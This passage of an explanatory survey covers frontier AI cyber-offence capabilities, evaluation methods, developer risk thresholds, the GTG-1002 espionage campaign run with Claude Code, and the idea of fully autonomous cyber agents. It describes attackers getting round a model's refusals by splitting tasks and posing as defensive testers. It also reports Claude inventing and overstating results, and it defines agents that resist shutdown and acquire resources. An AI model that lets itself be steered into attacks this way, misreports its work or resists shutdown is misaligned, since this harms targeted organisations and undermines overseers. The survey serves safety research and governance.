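# Frontier AI cyber-offence capabilities and the continuous study of models that could power fully autonomous cyber agents

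## How a cyberattack proceeds and how an AI model's part in it is tested

Cyber-offence capability is an AI model's ability to attack computer systems, or to help a person attack them. Interest centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train to write, reason and program. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of such models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks two years earlier, while Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks when the testers directed it to.

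A fully autonomous cyber agent would be an AI system that planned, carried out and sustained a whole campaign of attacks without human supervision. No single test can establish whether a model could power one, and each new release may change the answer, so evaluators keep repeating their tests and making them harder. The tests imitate parts of a real attack, so their results are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how one proceeds.

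### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages, partly so that defenders know where they can interrupt it. A well-known scheme from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin has seven stages, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, used this scheme as a starting point for tests at Google DeepMind. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a more detailed catalogue, ATT&CK, which sorts attackers' methods by the goal each one serves. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition lists 15 goals and 227 techniques for company networks. It also adds entries for techniques that use AI and for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

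In a hypothetical example, an attacker wants the drawings of an unreleased product from a forty-person firm that makes industrial valves. The firm has a website with a customer portal, a file server, some office laptops, and an outside contractor who maintains the machines two days a week.

The attacker begins with reconnaissance, gathering information about the firm, its staff and its systems. The attacker can learn a good deal about the software the firm runs from job advertisements, staff profiles and the portal itself. This work requires patience and judgement about which of several hundred facts will matter later.

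The attacker then needs initial access. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives two examples of how intruders get it: sending a deceptive message to a chosen employee, and attacking a weakness in a server that faces the public internet. The message requires fluent writing and an understanding of people, while attacking the server requires the technical skill to use an exploit, meaning code or a sequence of actions that uses a security flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. The valve-maker's portal runs old software with a known flaw, and the contractor has not yet installed the fix, so an exploit may already be in circulation. Otherwise the attacker might have to find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that this search can take an expert months.

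The portal runs under an account that can do little except serve web pages. To go further, the attacker needs higher privileges, ideally an administrator's, and looks for a misconfigured permission or another flaw that grants them. Detailed knowledge of operating systems helps at this stage.

Once the attacker controls one machine, they begin lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network. The contractor has left a password on the portal server and uses the same one for the file server. To discover this, the attacker has to explore the network, keep track of its layout, and work out that a password found on one machine may also work on another. Even if individual steps are easy, it is hard to maintain a coherent plan over hundreds of them, especially when many turn up nothing useful.

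The attacker reaches the objective on the file server and copies the drawings out of the network. An extortionist would probably lock the files as well. This step takes commercial as well as technical skill, because someone has to recognise which of ten thousand files are worth money.

Attackers have to worry about detection throughout an attack. A login with a stolen password looks like ordinary work, and attackers try to make their traffic resemble the firm's own. MITRE's current list separates this kind of hiding from sabotage of security tools. Hiding takes restraint and a good guess at what the defenders can see. Nobody watches the valve-maker's logs, but a large bank has a team that does little else, so hiding may be the hardest skill of all there.

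Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI matters most where it reduces the time, money or expertise needed for a stage that holds attackers back, which they call a bottleneck. To choose their tests, they drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The model they tested in early 2025, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 40% of the tasks on evading discovery and similar tradecraft, but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. Newer models score far higher on both, but the gap between the two results is still a reason not to treat any one score as a measure of a model's general skill at hacking.

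### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself produces text and cannot open a connection or run a program. An agent combines a model with software that acts on the model's output, and it works in a loop. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) is the first article in a series on the inner workings of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), at the core of the loop, the software takes the user's input and the model generates either a reply or a call to a tool.

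In an attack on the valve-maker, the loop would work roughly as follows. The model receives a goal, a description of its tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. It writes one action, such as a command that lists the machines it can reach. The software runs the command and adds the result, including any error messages, to the record. The model then receives the longer record and picks its next action. In the tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, the loop ended when the model found the answer or had used 30 turns, with one command per turn. Testers have since set far looser limits.

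The software around the model is called the scaffold. It supplies the loop, tools and memory, and it manages what the model sees, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, published in late 2025 by the security-testing company Irregular, describes models that generated correct commands but lost track of the network as their memory filled, or failed to change course when a route closed. Both models and scaffolds have improved since then, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to a given result. Anthropic expects that scaffolds will come to distinguish the most dangerous attackers more than the techniques they ask a model for do, because a good scaffold lets them chain the stages of an attack without human work in between.

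Each run also has a token budget, a cap on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. The cap has a large effect on scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some took as many as 50 million. The number of tokens needed grows with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model may fail only because the run stopped too soon. So AISI treats capability as a curve that rises with the budget, and treats a score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising. Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as it can in hacking by testing whether an exploit works.

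### Uplift and autonomy

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates the risk that a model strengthens human attackers from the risk that it attacks on its own.

Uplift is the gain in what a human attacker can achieve with a model's help. For example, someone who could never have written the exploit for the valve-maker's portal gets it from a model and carries out the rest of the attack by hand. Rodriguez and colleagues divide uplift into capability uplift, where more people can mount sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. With autonomy, the person only names the target, and the agent does everything from reconnaissance to stealing the drawings. Liu and colleagues expect such attacks to run at a scale and speed that people could not match. They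 would be limited by the price of computing rather than by the attacker's working hours.

An experiment at RAND, an American research institute, shows how much a model's ability to help a person can differ from its ability to work alone. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on hacking exercises that people had earlier attempted with the chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots had given those people no statistically significant uplift, and even the technically trained among them almost never solved the harder exercises in eight hours. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then solved each exercise in under an hour, while a human did little except deal with processes that had hung. The agent ran on newer models than the chatbots, so the comparison does not isolate what the agent's loop contributed. The experiment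 also does not fully separate the two abilities, since a novice who starts such an agent gains a great deal from a model that is working nearly alone.

### Three kinds of test

The most common test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained hacking exercise that the agent solves by finding a hidden string of characters. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that CTFs are appealing because a program can grade them by comparing two strings. Tasks from public contests also have a human baseline, because many people have already tried them. But the grade is all or nothing, so testers who want to know how far a failed run got must add checkpoints or go through its logs.

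A CTF can show that an agent has a particular skill, such as taking apart an unfamiliar program or breaking a weak cipher. It shows much less about whether the agent can carry out an intrusion. Ghanem criticises the usual CTF for running only on Linux servers, letting every machine see every other, and having no serious false trails and no one monitoring. Contestants also publish their solutions, which can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. Irregular keeps its own tasks private for that reason. It reports that success rates on Cybench, a public set, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks; Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. Sperisen and colleagues think CTFs may be close to saturation, where the best models solve nearly everything and the test can no longer rank them.

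Benchmarks built on real software flaws avoid the artificiality of the puzzles. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the code from before the fix, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Triggering a flaw may only crash the program. In *ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), agents receive the triggering input and must develop it into an exploit that runs forbidden code, and obtain a protected string as proof. The 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers, and the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.

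With two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15. Standard defences were switched off in these runs. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful runs with the defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. The strict scoring, on the other hand, lowered the counts. It excluded another 69 runs by Mythos Preview and 90 by GPT-5.5 that reached the protected string through a flaw other than the one supplied, a difference that would hardly matter to an attacker.

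Such a benchmark gives good evidence about the technical core of gaining first access and higher privileges. It gives almost no evidence about the rest of an intrusion, because the agent is given the flaw at the start, has no company network to explore and has nobody to hide from. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit and each agent had one attempt under a time limit. Mythos Preview was still adding successes when it had six hours instead of two.

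Testing a whole chain of attack steps requires a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines. AISI built its ranges, including the 32-step The Last Ones, in response to the shortcomings Ghanem describes. His design has several operating systems, firewalls between parts of the network, and clues placed far from where they become useful. For example, a document on one machine might reveal the layout of another segment. Testers can then see whether an agent explores, backtracks and uses what it finds in one part of the network in another. Ghanem thinks good ranges are scarce because the people able to build them are busy defending real systems.

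Ranges also leave out parts of a real attack. In those that Ghanem described in February 2025, the attacker started inside the network. AISI acknowledged in April 2026 that its ranges had no active defence (people or software that watch a network and respond during an attack) and that an agent paid no penalty for setting off alarms. Success on these ranges supports a claim about small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already has access. It would mostly answer whether an agent could attack the valve-maker, but not whether it could attack the bank. AISI and Sperisen and colleagues both concluded that the next tests would need active defenders.

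### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

Companies that sell access to frontier models put safeguards around them. Training makes a model refuse some requests, and separate filters scan the exchange and block it if it resembles an attack. Evaluators who measure capability commonly have these filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, refers to "deliberately permissive conditions". When a filter blocks a run, evaluators learn something about the filter but not how skilled the model is. They need to know the model's skill because an attacker may get past the filter, and because judging how strong a safeguard must be requires knowing what the model could do without it.

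Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with and without its default filters. It achieved its 120 successes under an OpenAI programme that lifts the filters for approved security research, but none with the filters on. The filters stopped 88.2% of the attempts before the agent had used a single tool, and the others never got past reconnaissance. Lifting the filters does not remove the refusals a model learned in training. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, refused 23, so a score with the filters off can still understate a model's ability.

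So the figure of 120 measures what GPT-5.5 can do without filters, and is weak evidence of what a customer would get from it. OpenAI (2026) makes the same distinction about outside tests of its models, saying that tests with lowered safeguards measure underlying capability, "not how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments".

The score of zero does not show how well the filters would hold against someone trying to get round them, because Wang and colleagues used their default prompt and report no such attempt. Not all public products block this kind of work, since Sperisen and colleagues solved their exercises with publicly available models and plain instructions. An attacker who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, does not face the developer's filters, so a test without filters comes close to the attacker's conditions.

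## What counts as dangerous cyber capability, 2023 to early 2026

In 2023, language models struggled with hacking exercises written for beginners, but developers began to write policies setting out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they would do once a model had them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea of these policies that year. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

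These policies centre on capability thresholds, which are preset levels of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company tied each level to a set of safeguards and promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

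OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains why the company planned for capability levels that no model had reached. OpenAI's tests had shown that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, could not yet cause severe harm through cyberattacks. The models' limited abilities had been the real protection, and once they improved enough, the company would depend on safeguards that took planning and coordination to build. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, argues for starting early because no small team of testers can draw out everything that the public will eventually get from a released model. A developer therefore has to set its thresholds low enough to allow for abilities its tests miss.

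### The definitions in force in December 2026

OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025, when the company reduced its levels to two, High and Critical. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified them. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, labelled the zero-day condition and the end-to-end condition in the table below.

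In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision had begun. OpenAI still applied the 2025 conditions in September, when it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical level.

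Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has only one threshold for cyberattacks, based on uplift. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. To comply with California law, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers.

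That law is SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its European counterpart is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both. It has three cyber tiers, and the upper two repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word.

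| Text | Ability or risk covered | Status and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, including by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets automatically, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations | Dates from April 2025; OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical, zero-day condition | With tools but no human intervention, finds zero-days and develops working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" | As above |
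| OpenAI, Critical, end-to-end condition | Given only a high-level goal, devises and carries out novel strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets | As above |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, cyber autonomy | No level in force | The version of May 2024 had one, for fully automating opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security |
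| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy; tiers for cyber offence in the compliance framework | Until February 2026, the policy listed "Cyber Operations" as an ability to investigate |
| EU code of practice | Risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems, for example by lowering barriers to entry or increasing an attack's impact | Published July 2025 |
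| California's SB 53 | Foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, for example by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | In force since January 2026 |

None of the developers' cyber thresholds covers everything that a fully autonomous cyber agent would need. OpenAI has not set High or Critical levels for long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction) or for a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. It treats both as subjects for research. Anthropic had a threshold for autonomous replication in 2023. In October 2024 it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted further tests, because it no longer believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered,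 called for stronger safeguards.

### What separates one definition from another

The definitions differ most in how much human involvement they allow. OpenAI's zero-day condition allows no human intervention, and its end-to-end condition allows a person only to state the goal. SB 53 likewise covers a cyberattack by a model only if it happens without meaningful human oversight. Google DeepMind instead asks how much more harm attackers could do than in a world without generative AI, so a model could meet its definition without acting alone.

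Novelty matters because defenders can fix a flaw they know about. A model can reach High by exploiting any flaw that is useful in real operations, known or unknown, but the zero-day condition counts only unknown flaws. The end-to-end condition requires the strategy to be new. OpenAI's example is a new method of command and control, the channel through which an attacker steers hijacked machines.

OpenAI does not define a hardened target or say how it differs from a "reasonably hardened" one. Meta's lowest cyber threshold is more specific. It appears in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The threshold is the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice, for example one that is fully patched and uses two-factor authentication.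 Compromising the valve-maker's network, with its old portal software and reused password, would not meet it.

Definitions treat the number of targets differently. OpenAI's High level concerns scaling up attacks, and its zero-day condition requires "many" systems without giving a figure. SB 53 applies its $1 billion damage threshold to a single incident, so a thousand unrelated thefts of $2 million each would fall outside its definition despite causing twice that damage in total. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how developers should weigh such cumulative harm against one very large attack.

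OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's minimum for financial damage is at least a hundred times lower. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. That may be why the policy has no cyber threshold. However, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, lists cyber risk among four catastrophic risks that the rules for developers should address.

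Suppose a model finds a zero-day in the valve-maker's portal software, which thousands of other firms also run, but a person has to write the exploit and carry out the attack. The model is not Critical, because both conditions require the model to do that work itself. Whether it is High depends on how one reads OpenAI's sentence. The model fails the specific test because it automates the discovery of flaws but not their exploitation. But the broader criterion is removing bottlenecks, and finding a zero-day can take an expert months. Since the word "including" makes the specific test only an example of that criterion, OpenAI could decide that removing this bottleneck is enough.

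Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much extra harm the discovery allows people to do. The EU code lists automated vulnerability discovery as one way a model can enable large attacks, so a developer would have to consider it. The cyberattack clause of SB 53 would not apply, because a person directs the attack.

If the model also wrote a working exploit, and the person only chose the victims and launched it, the model would easily qualify as High. It would also come closer to Critical, because the zero-day condition requires a model to find flaws and build exploits but not to launch them. Critical would still require it to do this in many hardened critical systems, and one portal program used by small firms falls far short of that. SB 53 might still not apply, depending on whether choosing the victims counts as meaningful oversight.

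### How strong an attacker

Developers also describe the attackers they worry about in loose terms. Microsoft refers to a "low-skilled actor", and OpenAI's second tier concerns uplift to "small organizations". RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) provides a more exact scale, which sorts attackers by operational capacity (OC). RAND wanted to determine how well a company must protect a model's parameters from theft, so each level describes the resources an attacker devotes to one operation.

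| Level | Typical attacker | Staff and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs and hobbyists | One capable person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers who take easy opportunities | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups; company insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Many state-backed groups, in routine operations | A hundred specialists for a year | Up to $10 million |
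| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | A thousand specialists, ahead of the public state of the art, for years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND paired these attackers with five levels of protection, a scheme Google DeepMind uses. For a model at its cyber uplift level, Google DeepMind recommends "Security level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It accepts that state attackers might want such a model, but recommends no stronger protection because defenders could respond to a theft with automated defences of their own, and because tighter security would slow its research.

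The scale also makes it possible to quantify uplift. If a model let one person with $10,000 do what had taken ten professionals several months, it would move that person from OC2 towards OC3. The comparison is weaker at higher levels. An OC4 attacker also has state resources, such as legal protection and the power to intercept communications, that even a model with the skills of a hundred specialists would not supply.

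Most company thresholds concern less skilled and less well-funded attackers. The Frontier Model Forum observes that they generally leave out what a highly skilled and well-funded group would gain, though such a group may be able to do the most damage. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its top level includes a model that helps a well-resourced expert develop new strategies against hardened targets.

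### Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

The Forum's February 2026 report describes what its members agreed on. Their thresholds concern either models that significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or systems that carry out whole attacks alone. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step.

To test for such abilities, the Frontier Model Forum advises a developer to start from a threat model, a worked-out account of who might attack what, and how. The developer breaks each attack into stages, much as Rodriguez and colleagues did, and looks for the bottlenecks where a model's help would matter most. It then chooses tests for those stages. The report names five abilities that would strongly indicate a crossed threshold if the model performed significantly better than existing tools:

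- planning an attack
- discovering a new zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining higher privileges, for example while moving through a network
- attacking a hardened target without human help

The developer should test the model before adding safeguards, again afterwards to see how much they reduce the danger, and once more as close to release as possible, since late training can change the model's abilities. Because no single test is enough, the Forum recommends combining automated tasks, expert probing, and controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. Controlled trials measure uplift most directly, because the other methods test the model rather than the person using it.

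This advice doesn't settle which combination of results shows that a model has crossed a threshold, and the Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows. Developers' results are also hard to compare because each developer builds its own scaffold. The report lists nine public benchmarks that members have cited, but only two were cited by more than one member. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cited Cybench. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cited SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair ordinary software and involves no hacking. The list is incomplete, but it includes no hacking benchmark that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cited.

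### The first model treated as High

OpenAI faced this decision that same month. Its models had improved quickly on capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming jobs, scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI attributed part of this improvement to its models' ability to work alone for longer, which makes it practical to try many possibilities in turn. In December the company expected the trend to continue and was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels".

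In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from end to end, and described the High designation as a precaution.

A score of 76% on isolated exercises could not show that a model had reached High, which refers to "reasonably hardened" targets or to flaws that matter in real operations. A low score is more informative, because a model that fails most such exercises is unlikely to manage a whole intrusion. OpenAI reasons similarly in its governance framework, where some tests can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not show that it has. The company reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. By that reasoning, the jump from 27%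 to 76% mattered because it removed a reason to be confident that the models were still below High.

Even without proof, the decision triggered requirements under the 2025 framework. OpenAI must protect a High model against theft and guard it against misuse before release. It must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company.

### Who decides what "hardened" means

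The February decision was cautious, but the wording would also have allowed OpenAI to wait. Terms such as "hardened" and "many" leave much to the judgment of the company that wants to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objects that High depends on automation, when models might greatly strengthen human attackers before they automate anything. OpenAI could reply that its reference to removing bottlenecks covers such models, but this relies on the same loose wording.

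The company also makes the decision itself. At OpenAI, a group of leaders makes a recommendation, top management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 revision, finds a similar weakness at Google DeepMind, which relies on its own judgement and has little accountability to outsiders.

The developers concede much of this. Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis". The Frontier Model Forum admits that its members have not agreed on what "significant" uplift means and have little agreement on what counts as best practice in security. They argue that exact definitions would soon be out of date, because defenders fix old flaws, researchers find new ones, and advanced techniques can become routine.

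The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy was too exact. It prescribed how often to test, which tasks to use and how wide a safety margin to keep. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, replaced a prescribed autonomy test with one it considered better, and in one domain had not designed its tests to establish the required sixfold margin. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

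This argument justifies flexible tests better than it justifies vague definitions. A developer can keep changing its tests and still state what they are meant to establish, as Meta did when it gave security patches and multi-factor authentication as examples of what a well-protected network has. OpenAI could likewise say which protections make a system "hardened" and roughly how many systems count as "many". When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it assumes that the model has, which reduces the risk that it will interpret these terms in its own favour. But OpenAI also decides how much doubt is enough to trigger that assumption.

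The consequences of crossing a threshold are also flexible. Google DeepMind may judge the added risk of a release to be low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, so a careless competitor can lower the standard DeepMind has to meet. Anthropic gave up its promise to keep risk at an acceptable level whatever other developers did, because a company that paused might lose ground to less careful ones. It now favours having outside bodies decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on its risk reports.

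## From AI-run attack steps to the idea of a fully autonomous agent, September 2025 to March 2026

OpenAI's Critical level describes a model that needs only a high-level goal to carry out a complete attack. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered a real espionage campaign in which a model did part of this. Its staff noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and traced it to a group they named GTG-1002, which they concluded was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

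The most detailed public report is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. It confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, although CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by reporting at least 30 breaches.

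### How the campaign divided the work

The attackers had built a software framework around Claude Code. A human operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical jobs, such as looking for weaknesses, checking whether a stolen password worked, or sorting stolen data. It gave each job to a separate instance of Claude. The framework tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one stage to the next and collected the results. It could work on several targets at once and resume an attack days later.

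Splitting the work also helped the group get around the refusals Claude had learned in training, because each job looked like routine security work to an instance without access to the rest. The operators also posed as employees of security firms and told the model it was helping with a defensive test. This worked until the sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems.

Most of the group's tools were existing, freely available security-testing programs, connected to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to other software. Anthropic concluded that the group's strength was in coordinating ordinary tools, so the approach could spread quickly to other attackers.

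Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. This is a share of the labour, not the share of attacks that ran without people or succeeded. Anthropic inferred it from the volume, speed and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second, far faster than anyone could type. But Anthropic gives no formula for weighing human judgement against automated requests.

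In one example from the account, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit and getting in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to take. In both cases, the person's share of the total time was roughly 1% to 14%.

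People made the most consequential decisions in those few minutes. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords for lateral movement, and decided which data to keep. An estimate of tactical work also leaves out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human work.

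The operators also had to check everything Claude claimed, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors are serious in a long attack because later steps build on earlier ones. An agent that wrongly records an administrator's password will plan its next moves around access it does not have. Software could take over some of the checking, such as testing whether a password works, but judging whether a stolen document is valuable is harder to automate.

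### What the sceptics doubted

Many security specialists were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have entered their systems. He added that the attackers used off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called the account "90% Flex 10% Value". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements. That still left the public unable to check the company's account.

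Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but listed details it had left out, including how often people had to intervene and which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools. These omissions matter for interpreting the 80 to 90% estimate, because conventional scanning programs also send many requests a second unattended. If much of the activity came from such programs directed by Claude, the high share of automated work is less remarkable.

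Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Anthropic's account partly answers him, since the attackers disguised the purpose of the work and still got a good deal of false output.

Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they had private ones, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Klein pointed to overlaps with known Chinese groups, the choice of targets, and office-like working hours. Their disagreement about the attackers' motives doesn't affect the evidence on what Claude did.

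The two sides disagreed less about autonomy than the headlines suggested. Klein said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He thought it would have taken a team of about ten without the model, so the model greatly increased what a skilled operator could do but did not replace the operator.

### The position in February 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey by an international group of experts, treats the campaign as semi-autonomous. The experts found no report of an AI system carrying out a real attack from beginning to end. They attributed this to AI agents being unreliable over long sequences of steps. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the attack, and could not recover from simple errors without help. People therefore still set the strategy, broke operations into manageable pieces, and stepped in when something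 went wrong.

The lack of reported cases is fairly weak evidence, because a developer sees only the use of its own models, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model leaves no record with any developer. Tests provided firmer evidence, but they covered models from 2025.

The experts also considered malware that contacts an AI service while it runs. Researchers had found only experimental examples, which a provider could disable by suspending the attacker's account, much as Anthropic had done with GTG-1002. An attacker could avoid this by putting a model inside the malware, but the experts judged current models too large for that. An autonomous attacker therefore needed both skill at breaking in and somewhere to run that its opponents could not easily switch off.

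### The definition of a HACCA

In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a detailed study by Ee, Rosen and colleagues of what such an attacker would need. They used the term HACCA for a fully autonomous cyber agent and thought such systems might be possible by the end of the decade.

Their definition requires a HACCA to have two sets of capabilities. Its offensive capabilities let it carry out multi-stage attacks on well-defended networks over weeks or longer while hiding from the defenders and keeping its access. Its operational capabilities let it keep itself running by setting up servers, obtaining money and computing power, coordinating its copies and resisting shutdown. Most hacking tests measure only the offensive capabilities.

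Ee and colleagues also require that a HACCA be able to run an operation at RAND's level OC3, which corresponds to a team of ten professionals. They chose this minimum for two reasons. First, attackers at OC3 move from taking easy opportunities to running planned campaigns that can seriously damage well-defended targets, as criminals did in the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. Second, operations of this size can serve governments' aims, such as high-priority espionage or preparing access to an enemy's infrastructure before a conflict. This makes defence a matter of national security and gives states a reason to build such agents themselves.

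Klein's estimate of a ten-person team puts GTG-1002's campaign near this minimum in staffing. But the campaign was still far from a HACCA, because people had built the framework and approved the important steps, and it depended entirely on accounts that Anthropic could close.

### Five tactics for staying in operation

The operational side consists of five tactics, and an agent working alone needs all of them. A human operator can handle some of them for the agent, but every contact between the two gives investigators another chance to trace the operator.

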